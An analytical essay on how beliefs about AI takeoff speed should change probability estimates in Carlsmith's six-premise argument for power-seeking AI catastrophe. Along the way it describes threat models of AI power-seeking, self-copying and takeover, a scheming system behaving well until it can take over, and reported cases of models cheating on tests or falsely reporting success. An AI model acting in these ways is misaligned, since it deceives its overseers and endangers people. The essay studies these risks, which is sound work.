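# How takeoff speed should enter estimates of AI catastrophe: the misalignment premise, the correction premise, or both

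## The premises, takeoff speed and the rule for multiplying probabilities

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often try to estimate the probability that it will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. One much-discussed route starts with misalignment, in which an AI system pursues objectives its developers did not intend, and continues with power-seeking, in which the system acts to gain and keep control over money, computers, institutions or people. Because there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency, estimators break the route into steps, or premises, judge how likely each one is, and multiply the probabilities. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), which borrows methods from other industries, treats breaking scenarios down as a basic principle,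 because an assessor can turn a small piece of a scenario into a specific question and model it.

Someone who has such a list of premises and then comes to expect a fast takeoff must decide which probabilities to change. Takeoff is the passage of frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) from a stated level of capability to a much higher and riskier one. If takeoff is short, developers may release systems before they have learned to align them, and companies and governments may have too little time to react once those systems misbehave. These effects concern different premises, so a belief about speed could change the probability of either or both.

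### Six premises and their numbers

The running example is the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It covers the period up to 2070 and a class of AI it calls APS systems. These have advanced capability, meaning they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion; they plan; and they are strategically aware, meaning they model fairly accurately what they would gain from holding power over people. Carlsmith gave each premise a credence, a degree of belief written as a percentage. The short labels in the table come from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), which criticizes the argument.

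| Premise | In plain words | Credence, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possibility | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment Difficulty | Building APS systems that will not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will, but that look attractive to deploy anyway | 40% | 20.8% |
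| 4. Power-Seeking | Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Disempowerment | The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe | This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith's central estimate varied with his mood between about 1% and 10%, and high-end numbers for the premises gave about 40%. These figures date from 2021. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, written when he changed jobs in late 2025, he wrote of a "double-digit" probability that AI destroys humanity's whole future. Some researchers give higher estimates. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*,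 reports that Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, and that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts it at about 50% without giving a date. The 2021 numbers remain useful because they show how this kind of estimate is constructed.

In premise 3, the misalignment premise, Carlsmith claims that it is harder to build a "practically PS-aligned" system (PS stands for power-seeking) than one that lacks this property but still looks good enough to use. A system is practically PS-aligned if faults in its objectives never lead it to seek power on the inputs it will actually receive. Failures of competence, such as a trading program losing money because it misjudged a share price, do not count as misalignment. Premise 3 can be true even if nobody ever uses a misaligned system. Premise 4 covers whether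 someone does and how much harm follows.

Carlsmith's six-step argument has no separate premise for correction, by which he means noticing an AI system's unwanted power-seeking and stopping it before it succeeds. Some cases might be easy, as when a laboratory notices a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. Rooting out a system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers would be much harder. Correction can make either premise 4 or premise 5 false, depending on when it succeeds. If a good response to early, small incidents keeps the damage below $1 trillion, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, premise 4 is false. If the damage passes that mark and people contain the systems afterwards, premise 4 is true and premise 5 is false.

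Multiplying the credences for premises 4 and 5 gives 26%, the implied probability of disempowerment if the first three premises hold. The other 74% includes both successful correction and cases where the misaligned systems are too limited to do the damage described in premise 4.

None of the six premises mentions takeoff speed, so an estimator who expects a fast takeoff has to express that belief by changing probabilities already in the table. For illustration, raising premise 3 from 40% to 60% increases the total from 5.1% to 7.7%. Raising premise 5 from 40% to 60% instead has the same effect, and raising both increases the total to 11.6%. A reader can't tell from the arithmetic whether the second increase represents a separate effect of speed or counts the first effect twice.

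### Conditional probability and the chain rule

A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the supposition that another has happened. Take a house with a backup generator. Over 100 winter nights the mains power fails on 10. The generator is also out of order on 10 nights, but these do not fall evenly: 4 of them are among the 10 nights with a power cut, and 6 are among the other 90. The plain probability that the generator is out of order is therefore 10%, while its conditional probability, given a power cut, is 4 in 10, or 40%. The house goes dark on 4 nights in 100, and the correct multiplication gives that figure:

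10% (power cut) × 40% (generator out of order, given a power cut) = 4%

Multiplying the two plain probabilities, 10% by 10%, would give 1%, a quarter of the true figure.

Under the chain rule, also called the multiplication rule, the probability of A and B together equals the probability of A times the probability of B given A. For a third event C, one multiplies again by the probability of C given both A and B, and so on for further events. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the rule holds even when the events are not independent, that is, when learning about one changes the probability of another. They use it to multiply the probability of a civilization-scale catastrophe by the probability of an existential outcome given that catastrophe.

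Multiplying probabilities that are not conditional on one another generally requires the events to be independent. Sienicki and Sienicki also consider the separate chances of avoiding extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, each given the same hazardous process. They warn that the product of these three chances is not, in general, the chance of avoiding all three outcomes.

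In an appendix, Carlsmith cut his argument to three premises, leaving out the one about incentives. His credence in the alignment premise then fell from 40% to 35%, because without strong incentives a misaligned system is less likely to look attractive to deploy. Of 100 futures in which APS systems are possible, 80 have strong incentives, and the alignment premise is true in 40% of those, or 32. If the premise is true in 35 of the full 100, it is true in only 3 of the 20 futures without strong incentives, or 15%. The probability of the alignment premise is therefore 15%, 35% or 40% depending on what the estimator takes as given, and only the 40% belongs in the six-step product.

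So each premise has to be judged as if the earlier ones had already come true. For premise 5, the estimator must suppose that APS systems are possible, that the incentives to build them are strong, that alignment proved much the harder task, and that misaligned systems have already caused more than $1 trillion of damage. The early safeguards were not enough in that world, and the estimator should take this into account when judging how well companies and governments would cope with what comes next. Doubts about the earlier premises should not affect the estimate for premise 5. Someone who thinks alignment will probably turn out to be easy has a reason to lower the probability of premise 3, but lowering premise 5 for the same reason would count that doubt twice.

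This is hard, and Carlsmith warned that people may fail to imagine what they would believe after learning that the earlier premises were true. They will then treat the premises as less correlated than they are, which makes the product too low when the premises tend to be true together. He also noted that people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so a longer list of premises tends to produce a smaller total. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, calls this kind of error the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". But merging premises has a drawback too, since a short list can hide how many separate things must go wrong. Carlsmith's three-premise version also came out at about 5%, though he regarded it as only a modest check because he had grown used to thinking in six steps.

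The wording of a premise does not always show what it takes as given. Thorstad restates all six as unconditional claims, which suits an examination of whether the arguments for them succeed, but the 2021 percentages do not carry over to those versions. The 65% for premise 4 is the probability that it is true if the first three premises are true, and the probability that all four are true is 13.5%.

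Even a correct product can understate the total risk, because catastrophe could happen when one of the premises is false. For example, someone might build and deploy misaligned APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treated his product as a lower bound and considered adding a percentage point or two. Other estimators include the extra routes in the formula. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) starts with the probability that transformative AI arrives and takes over, followed by two branches that end in doom, one in which the AI is misaligned and another in which it is aligned but not corrigible, meaning that people cannot correct it. The formula multiplies the probabilities along each branch and adds the results, because the two branches cannot both happen. In that formula, misalignment after a takeover is enough for doom, whereas in the six-step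 argument people might still correct misaligned systems. Where a belief about takeoff speed should enter an estimate therefore depends on how the particular argument is structured.

### Takeoff and common causes

Carlsmith describes takeoff as the transition from some level of frontier capability A, already more advanced than the AI of 2021, to a much higher and riskier level B. Takeoff speed depends only on how much calendar time that transition takes. A fast takeoff need not break with past trends or leave one company or country far ahead of the rest. Carlsmith thinks speed can make an important difference, but that serious risk can arise without a fast takeoff, so the six-step argument does not depend on one. Researchers at Open Philanthropy treated takeoff speed and the risk from power-seeking AI as separate questions. Carlsmith recalls that an early summary of the hypotheses they were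 investigating was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad", with a report on takeoff speeds under "fast" and his own work on power-seeking under "bad". Someone who takes a forecast of speed from one report and an estimate of risk from another therefore has to work out how to combine them.

Combining the premises' probabilities takes care because takeoff speed may be a common cause, a factor that changes the probability of two or more premises at once. In the house with the generator, suppose that floods bring down the power lines and also swamp the shed where the generator stands. A power cut doesn't damage the generator, but it is evidence of a flood, which raises the probability that the generator is dead from 10% to 40%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies similar reasoning to safety techniques. Developers who layer several techniques hope that one will work where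 another fails, but if they all fail under the same conditions, the risk is much higher than it would otherwise be. The paper tentatively concludes that many of these failure conditions are shared, though with notable variation between techniques.

Takeoff speed could be a common cause, like the flood. If a short takeoff makes developers more likely to deploy misaligned systems and also makes correction more likely to fail, then learning that misaligned systems are in use is evidence that takeoff was fast. The probability that correction fails, given misalignment, has to reflect that evidence. This reasoning depends on speed affecting the misalignment premise, which is disputable for premise 3 as Carlsmith words it, because a technical problem may be equally hard whether the world has two years to solve it or twenty.

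## Defining takeoff speed so that it can be given a probability

To put a probability on "fast takeoff", an estimator needs a start level of AI capability (A), an end level (B) and bands of calendar time for getting from A to B, for instance under one year, one to three years, and over three years. The bands must not overlap, and together they must cover every future in which AI reaches A, including those in which it never reaches B, so that their probabilities add up to 100%.

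The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, comes with estimates in this form. It can measure takeoff as the time from the Automated Coder, an AI able to replace an AI project's entire coding staff, to artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 30% chance that this takes less than a year and a 60% chance that it takes less than three. These figures imply a 30% chance that it takes between one and three years and a 40% chance that it takes longer or that ASI never arrives.

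### Choosing the start and end levels

Whether a forecast counts as fast or slow can depend on the choice of levels. In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, built a model of takeoff around compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training AI. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, Davidson expected about three years to pass between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. Superintelligence would follow 1 to 12 months later. The takeoff to superintelligence therefore lasts three to four years if measured from 20% of jobs, but a year or less if measured from 100%.

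Later definitions start closer to the automation of AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's November forecast, concentrates on two milestones between the Automated Coder and superintelligence. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), written for the research organization Forethought, Davidson no longer starts from a share of jobs.

| Source | The clock starts when | The clock stops when |
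|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model, in Astral Codex Ten | AI could do 20% of jobs, by economic value | AI could do 100% of jobs |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | AI can replace a project's whole coding staff (Automated Coder) | AI's lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional, on virtually all cognitive tasks (ASI) |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI (Superhuman AI Researcher) | AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks (Top-Expert-Dominating AI) |
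| Davidson, November 2026 | AI fully automates AI research and development | AI reaches superintelligence |

For the six-premise argument, the start level should lie near the point where APS systems first appear. The years in which AI can do a fifth of all jobs may help researchers prepare, but they cannot catch a misaligned APS system in those years if none exists yet. The start level is also more useful if outsiders can tell when AI has reached it. In the 2023 model, "could do" means that the AI is capable enough in principle, whether or not any company uses it for the work, so employment statistics would not show when AI reached that level.

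The end level has to be a capability, not an outcome. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several things that people forecast under the word "timelines", including an AI with particular abilities, a visible AI takeover, and a point of no return after which human decisions no longer change the result. The point of no return is the outcome people fear, but it arrives only if correction has failed. Using it as the end level would therefore put the answer to the correction premise into the definition of speed.

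### Five ideas under one word

Carlsmith distinguished five variants of takeoff, and only one of them is about its length:

- A fast takeoff takes little calendar time.
- A discontinuous takeoff goes much faster than past trends would have led people to expect.
- A concentrated takeoff leaves one actor far more capable or powerful than the rest.
- In an intelligence explosion, AI speeds up AI research, which yields better AI, which speeds up research further.
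- In recursive self-improvement, a particular AI system improves itself and uses each gain to make the next.

Many people now use "recursive self-improvement" more loosely, to mean any situation in which AI does most of the work of improving AI. That is closer to what Carlsmith calls an intelligence explosion.

These variants often do not occur together. Davidson's 2023 forecast describes a takeoff that is continuous but fast. Astral Codex Ten compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than its neighbor but the slope is steep. Davidson now argues that fully automating AI research would make progress much faster even if progress did not keep accelerating, so a fast takeoff does not require an intelligence explosion. It does not require a single leader either. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expected roughly the events of the group's earlier *AI 2027*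 scenario, but did not expect any one company to have as large a lead as the fictional company in the scenario.

Estimates go wrong when the meaning changes between the forecast and the premise. Suppose an estimator reads a forecast of length and gives a 50% chance to a takeoff of under two years. When the estimator reaches the correction premise, "fast takeoff" calls up a picture of one company with an overwhelming lead and no rival able to contain its systems. In that picture correction fails 80% of the time, so the estimator writes down 80% for every fast takeoff. But the picture is of a concentrated takeoff. If only 30% of fast takeoffs are concentrated, and correction fails in 40% of the others, the right figure for fast takeoffs is:

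(30% × 80%) + (70% × 40%) = 52%

If correction fails in 30% of slow takeoffs, the overall probability that it fails is 41% under the consistent definition and 55% under the shifting one. These numbers are invented, but shifting the definition is an easy mistake to make because each half of the reasoning looks sensible on its own. An estimator who thinks concentration matters should give it a separate probability within each band of speed.

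### Default speed and realised speed

A forecast of takeoff speed can also refer to either of two speeds. The default speed is how fast takeoff would go if nobody slowed it in response to danger. The realised speed is how fast it actually goes, after any pauses, regulation or other responses. A chip shortage lowers both, because it slows AI whether or not anyone is worried. A moratorium after an accident lowers only the realised speed.

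Imagine 100 futures in which AI would, by default, go from A to B in one year. In 40 of them, a warning shot (an early, containable case of unwanted power-seeking) persuades governments to halt development for four years, so takeoff lasts five. Correction succeeds in 30 of those 40 futures and in 15 of the other 60. If we sort the futures by realised speed, correction appears to have a 75% chance of succeeding in a slow takeoff and a 25% chance in a fast one.

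The default speed was the same in all 100 futures, so the figures can't show how a slower default would affect correction, or that it would make correction three times as likely. An estimator who learned that AI research was proving hard to automate, and so expected a longer takeoff, would have no basis in these figures for moving from 25% towards 75%. Governments paused in the 40 futures because they noticed a danger and acted on it, which is a large part of what correction means. The pause may well have helped by giving researchers four more years, but it is still a step in correction and can't also be counted as an outside cause of it. The estimate should therefore treat default speed as the cause and include pauses in the correction premise.

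Forecasters have not always distinguished the two. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they had been unclear. Their documentation implied that they had adjusted for non-technical slowdowns, but some of them had explicitly assumed there would be none. They now forecast what will happen if things go as fast as technically feasible, which is a default speed. Lifland's 30%, 30% and 40% date from before this clarification, so it is uncertain which kind of speed they describe.

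A forecast can cause a slowdown. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, then use the result to argue for an industry-wide pause. If companies paused in response, takeoff would take longer than forecast, but the forecast could still have been right about the default speed.

Default speed also depends partly on misalignment. In the August update by Lifland and colleagues, Brendan Halstead thought that AI systems' weaknesses in "epistemics and alignment" might become the bottleneck on automating coding, and that they have probably already reduced how much AI helps engineers. If an AI agent cheats on a test or hides a failed experiment, someone has to find out and redo the work. But misalignment could also speed takeoff up. A developer willing to use a misaligned system need not wait for a better one, and a system that seeks power has a reason to work hard on research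 that makes its successors stronger. An estimator who assumes the misalignment premise is true may therefore need to revise the speed bands, though the direction isn't obvious.

### What current measurements say about speed

The most direct evidence about the present is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an outside evaluator of AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks with access to internal data. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures models' capability from their benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models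 from all developers gives 1.4. METR guessed that AI's contribution to research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Most of the evidence behind that 80% is not public. Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. Even the basic trend is hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in pace. The unreleased models make that view much harder to defend.

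*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a running thread, raised a more serious objection after METR published. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length. Anthropic's rate did not change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic was getting the same benefit a year late. That would be a one-time increase, with no reason to expect another, whereas automated research could keep speeding itself up. METR accepts that factors other than AI probably contributed to the late-2025 increase. Its case that AI is the main cause now rests on the redacted material, so outsiders can't settle the dispute.

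People also measure how much faster researchers work, and those figures are much larger, for reasons Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability depends on training compute and on better methods. If the two used to contribute equally, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling total progress requires methods to improve three times as fast (1 + 1 becomes 1 + 3). Finding better methods takes both labor and compute for experiments. In a simple model that weights these equally, tripling the rate with the same compute takes 3², or nine, times the labor. Cotra works with a range of four to nine, then raises the estimate to perhaps ten because new ideas get harder to find as research speeds up. Kwa (2026) starts from an eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's contributors merge each day, but concludes only that coding agents alone have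 more than doubled researchers' effective output. An estimator who mistook a tenfold gain in labor for a tenfold gain in AI progress would expect a far shorter takeoff than the evidence supports.

Even the correct figure of about two is not a takeoff speed. It is a rate of progress before the start levels in the newer definitions, since by METR's account AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. To get from a rate to a length, one needs to know how far B lies from A and how the rate will change on the way. Suppose the distance equals eight years of progress at the old rate:

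- At a steady doubled rate, takeoff lasts four years.
- If the rate starts at double and doubles again after every two years' worth of progress, takeoff lasts just under two years (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛).
- If the rate falls back to normal after the first two years' worth, takeoff lasts seven years.

All three are consistent with today's measurement. Davidson therefore treats the METR report as strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating after that. The doubt is mainly about compute. Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra research labor is nearly useless without more chips, but it doesn't show whether a shortage of compute will cap progress at several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks over the next twelve months (also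 noted in Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

### Forecasts of takeoff length

Lifland and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from METR. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance, depending on the forecaster, that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. No Superhuman AI Researcher existed when they published on November 10, 2026, so if Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives before 2028, the gap between the two will be less than fourteen months. Their forecasts therefore imply at least a 35–65% chance of a gap that short, if nobody deliberately slows things down.

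This figure is much higher than Lifland's earlier 30% for a takeoff of under a year, but it covers a narrower range of capabilities. It runs from Superhuman AI Researcher to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which lies within the range the 30% covers, from Automated Coder to superintelligence. The narrower range would take less time to cross even if the forecasters had not changed their minds about speed, so an estimator can't simply replace the 30% with the newer number.

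Other considerations shift the estimates in both directions. In their August update, Lifland and colleagues began to model the time needed to train new systems with improved methods, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead set a minimum takeoff time of six months in a quarter of the simulations to allow for unforeseen bottlenecks. But Halstead also expected that automating work on computer hardware, which the model leaves out, would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thinks that some people are overreacting to METR.

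These forecasts share much of their evidence, so their agreement is less informative than it seems. The AI Futures Project describes many of its model's inputs as intuitive guesses, and Kokotajlo trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on when takeoff would begin. I don't think the evidence since December 2025 establishes new percentages for the transition from Automated Coder to superintelligence.

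## When speed belongs in the misalignment premise

An estimator can word the misalignment premise as a technical fact, that aligned systems are hard to build, or as an outcome, that people will build and use misaligned ones. Takeoff speed can change the outcome but not the technical fact. Carlsmith illustrates the difference with aviation. If engineers could not build planes that reliably stayed in the air, we would expect people not to fly, rather than to keep flying and dying in crashes.

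Estimators can test whether their misalignment premise depends on takeoff speed by holding difficulty fixed, halving the default takeoff time, and checking whether the premise's probability changes. If it does not, speed belongs elsewhere in the estimate.

### Halving the time available

Suppose that takeoff would last four years by default, and that difficulty means the amount of research alignment needs, measured in years of work at today's pace. An estimator gives a 30% chance that two years of work are enough, a 20% chance that alignment needs between two and four years, and a 50% chance that it needs more than four or cannot be done at all. Now shorten takeoff to two years and leave those beliefs alone. With these invented numbers, the three common wordings behave differently:

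| Wording of the premise | Four-year takeoff | Two-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| "Alignment is hard" (it needs more than four years of work) | 50% | 50% |
| "Alignment will not be solved in time" | 50% | 70% |
| "A misaligned system will be deployed" | 35% | 45% to 59% |

The first probability does not change, because alignment takes as much work as before. The second rises by 20 percentage points, because researchers now run out of time in the futures where alignment takes two to four years.

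The third also depends on how developers behave. Say that someone deploys a misaligned system in 60% of the futures where alignment is unsolved, and in 10% of those where a solution exists but a careless developer ignores it. For the four-year takeoff that gives:

(50% × 60%) + (50% × 10%) = 35%

With two years and developers as careful as before, the result is (70% × 60%) + (30% × 10%) = 45%. If haste also raises the 60% to 80%, the result rises to 59%.

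The first two wordings both start at 50%, so it is easy to switch between them without noticing. An estimator who gives "alignment is hard" 50%, then raises it to 70% after reading a forecast of fast takeoff, has switched to a different premise. The switch is harmless if the later premises are judged on the new wording, but it counts speed twice if one of them already covers whether research finishes in time.

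Carlsmith's premise 3 resembles the first wording but includes a date. He explains his 40% partly by the chance that alignment won't be "that hard" by the time anyone can build APS systems, and notes that 50 years is a long time to make progress. Difficulty in this sense depends on which techniques exist when APS systems first become possible. If takeoff starts then, halving its length can change the techniques available for the more capable systems that follow, but not those available at the start.

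Speed can also affect whether a system counts as aligned. Practical PS-alignment depends on the inputs a system actually receives, and Carlsmith thinks it is easier to ensure when a system is used in conditions like those it was tested in. In a fast takeoff, other AI systems may transform markets and software within months of the test. The same system, with the same objectives, could be practically aligned in a slow takeoff and misaligned in a fast one. So takeoff speed affects the probability of premise 3 as he words it, probably a little for the first APS systems and more for their successors.

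### Why less time might mean more misalignment

The simplest way a fast takeoff can make misalignment more likely is by leaving researchers less time to work on alignment. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) describes two feedback loops, one in which AI systems help people build more capable AI and another in which they help people handle more capable AI safely. He is most afraid of futures where the first loop runs at full strength while safety still depends on human researchers, who are slow and scarce. Those researchers won't have enough time unless alignment needs only a little work or developers deliberately hold back.

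Warning shots are worth less in such a takeoff too. If the first serious ones come shortly before highly capable systems, researchers have little time to work out what went wrong and train the next systems differently. (Failing to stop the misbehaving system itself is a matter for the correction premise.)

Developers also learn from each generation of models before they build the next. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes a plan that depends on this. It starts with an AI agent that is not scheming, meaning that it is not strategically pursuing a hidden objective. That agent helps gather evidence about whether its successor is scheming, the successor does the same for the next agent, and so on up to superintelligence. The hope is that each step in capability is small enough for one agent's research to cover the next.

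A takeoff can become twice as fast without larger steps between models. If developers release models twice as often and each improves by the usual amount, they get as many rounds of learning as before, with half the time for each. If they instead keep the old schedule and each model improves by twice as much, they get half as many rounds, and what they taught one model has to carry over a gap twice as large. The fewer rounds and larger gaps in this second case are the same change, so an estimator should not raise the probability separately for each.

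Rohin Shah, who leads work on the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind, doubts that the gaps will be large. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in December 2025 and published in 2026, he said that even an intelligence explosion would probably be smooth relative to the compute and labor that go into it, even if it happened quickly. Developers could then predict roughly how capable the next model would be. Its alignment would be harder to predict, because small changes in post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's behavior, can have big effects. One gap exists at any speed, because at some point AI goes from being unable to take over to being able to. A system that knew where that point was could behave well until it reached it.

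The last mechanism is pressure to skip testing. Alignment work takes time away from capability work, so a developer afraid of losing its place may cut back on alignment, which gives its rivals a reason to do the same. When capabilities advance twice as fast, a developer loses twice as much ground by spending a month on testing. Shah says that launch schedules already limit what his team can do, because companies want to release a finished model quickly, so any test they require before launch has to be short.

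He would rather test at intervals and set the alarm threshold well below the danger level. He argues that a model that was under the threshold a month ago won't have improved enormously since. But this argument depends on takeoff speed. If a year of progress at today's rate happened in a month, a month-old test would be as out of date as a year-old test is now. Developers would then have to schedule tests by how much compute and labor they had used.

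It is harder to say how much of the haste is due to takeoff speed. Carlsmith points out that drug companies also race to be first, without an obvious race to the bottom on safety, possibly because of regulation and legal liability. Competition between AI companies may also cause a fast takeoff. The halve-the-time test should therefore hold both competition and difficulty fixed, and count only the extra haste that comes from having less time.

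### Misalignment that comes from the training method

Shah doubts that catastrophic misalignment is the default mainly because of how he expects AI systems to be trained, which has little to do with takeoff speed. He grants that developers could easily train deceptive AI systems by accident. But he expects them to use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, on tasks lasting a week or a month at most. The natural result is a system that seeks whatever reward it can get within that period, whereas taking over the world makes sense only for much longer-term goals. Shah considers it plausible that deception learned on short tasks would generalize to long ones, but he does not think one should predict it.

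If he is right, the important variable is the length of the training tasks. Two developers who use the same method should get similar systems even if one takes a year and the other takes four. Several of the problems in Carlsmith's 2021 report also come from the training method. For example, an AI trained to find the exit of a maze, when a green arrow marks every exit, may learn to look for green arrows instead, and this is just as likely in a slow takeoff as in a fast one.

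A slow takeoff gives people more time to notice a mistake, understand it and change the training. So the chance that a fault survives until deployment depends on takeoff speed, even when speed has nothing to do with the fault's cause. Shah himself expects developers to see many problems in advance and act on them, which takes time.

One argument that haste makes misalignment less likely concerns how soon takeoff begins, not how fast it goes. In April 2025 Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of the day were scheming. He reasoned that if AI able to do top-level alignment research arrives soon, it will probably resemble those models and may not scheme either. A short takeoff covers the same increase in capability as a long one, so the systems at the end of it may be just as unfamiliar.

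### Research done per unit of capability

The strongest challenge to counting speed here is that AI can also do alignment research. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems speed up capability research by doing more of it, and Shah's answer is to use the same systems for alignment. He believes most useful alignment research is fairly ordinary machine learning, in which researchers look at current problems, forecast those in the next few models, perhaps a year ahead, and fix them. This is so similar to capability research that AI that greatly speeds up one should speed up the other, provided the company is willing to devote the compute. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) also expects large productivity gains for both groups of researchers, and questions how clearly the two groups can be distinguished.

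If that is right, an estimator should stop counting months and count research per unit of capability gained:

alignment research done during takeoff = (research per year ÷ capability gained per year) × distance from A to B

If AI doubles both rates, takeoff lasts half as long and researchers do the same amount of work. In the earlier example, the probability that alignment will not be solved in time falls from 70% back to 50%. If alignment research becomes only 50% faster, a two-year takeoff contains three years' worth of work, and the probability is between 50% and 70%.

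Alignment research could also speed up more than capability progress. In Cotra's simple model, nine times the labor triples the rate of finding better methods but only doubles the rate of total progress. If alignment research gets the same ninefold increase in labor and responds as the search for better methods does, it triples while capability progress doubles. Each step in capability then comes with one and a half times as much alignment research as before. The gain could be larger still because, according to Carlsmith, alignment experiments often need much less compute than capability experiments. He adds that this could change if the main, early stage of training produced schemers, since researchers would then have to repeat that compute-heavy stage many times.

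This works only if whatever makes takeoff fast also speeds up alignment research. If takeoff is fast because developers have obtained many more chips, alignment research doesn't automatically speed up too. Companies also have to choose to spend resources on it. Carlsmith lists too little compute, too few staff and too little attention from leaders among the ways alignment research could fail even with excellent automated researchers.

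The research also has to come early enough. Carlsmith's goal is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. If AI automates capability research first, the alignment MVP may arrive deep into an intelligence explosion, when much of the time is gone and scheming is more likely. AI is best used on alignment when it can do the work but cannot yet do catastrophic harm, and a faster takeoff shortens that period. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* expects no buffer between the first expert AI scientist and the wide use of AI agents in high-stakes settings. A takeoff could include enough alignment research in total and still end badly if most of it came after the first misaligned systems were in use. For this reason, Carlsmith thinks extra time would remain extremely valuable even if developers did automate alignment research.

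According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, Shah expects the first automated researchers to be expensive and inefficient, so that years pass between the first automation and a full explosion. His optimism therefore depends partly on a slow takeoff, and an estimator can't simply apply it to a takeoff of a few months. Forecasting problems a year ahead is a modest aim today, but in a one-year takeoff it would mean foreseeing everything between A and B. Shah also doubts that governance will keep up. If deployment rules lag, the premise in its third wording can become more probable even when alignment research keeps pace.

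### Whether the research would be right

*Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan* (Wiblin, 2026) attributes a plan of this kind to all the major developers. The companies have started on it. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that current models, given a description and some supervision, can write the code for an experiment, run it and plot the results. It classes such uses as the first of four levels of automation.

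Bowkis and colleagues think the plan could fail even if no AI tries to sabotage it. Capability researchers can usually train a model, measure what they want with a benchmark and adjust. But alignment researchers can't safely put a powerful system in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what it does. They have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how well the results apply to the powerful system. People are often bad at such judgments. An AI trained on human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers miss, because training removes the ones they catch.

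Individually sound results can also lead to a false conclusion. Suppose three tests each miss a misaligned system 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, all three fail together in 0.1% of cases. If half of each test's misses come from one assumption that all three share, they fail together in at least 5% of cases. Faster research doesn't solve this, because adding a hundred tests built on the same assumption wouldn't reduce that 5%. Research per unit of capability could therefore hold steady or rise while the chance of deploying a misaligned system stayed the same.

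The paper gives examples of present-day errors. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are fairly easy to catch for now, but they expect that to change as AI takes on work that is harder to check.

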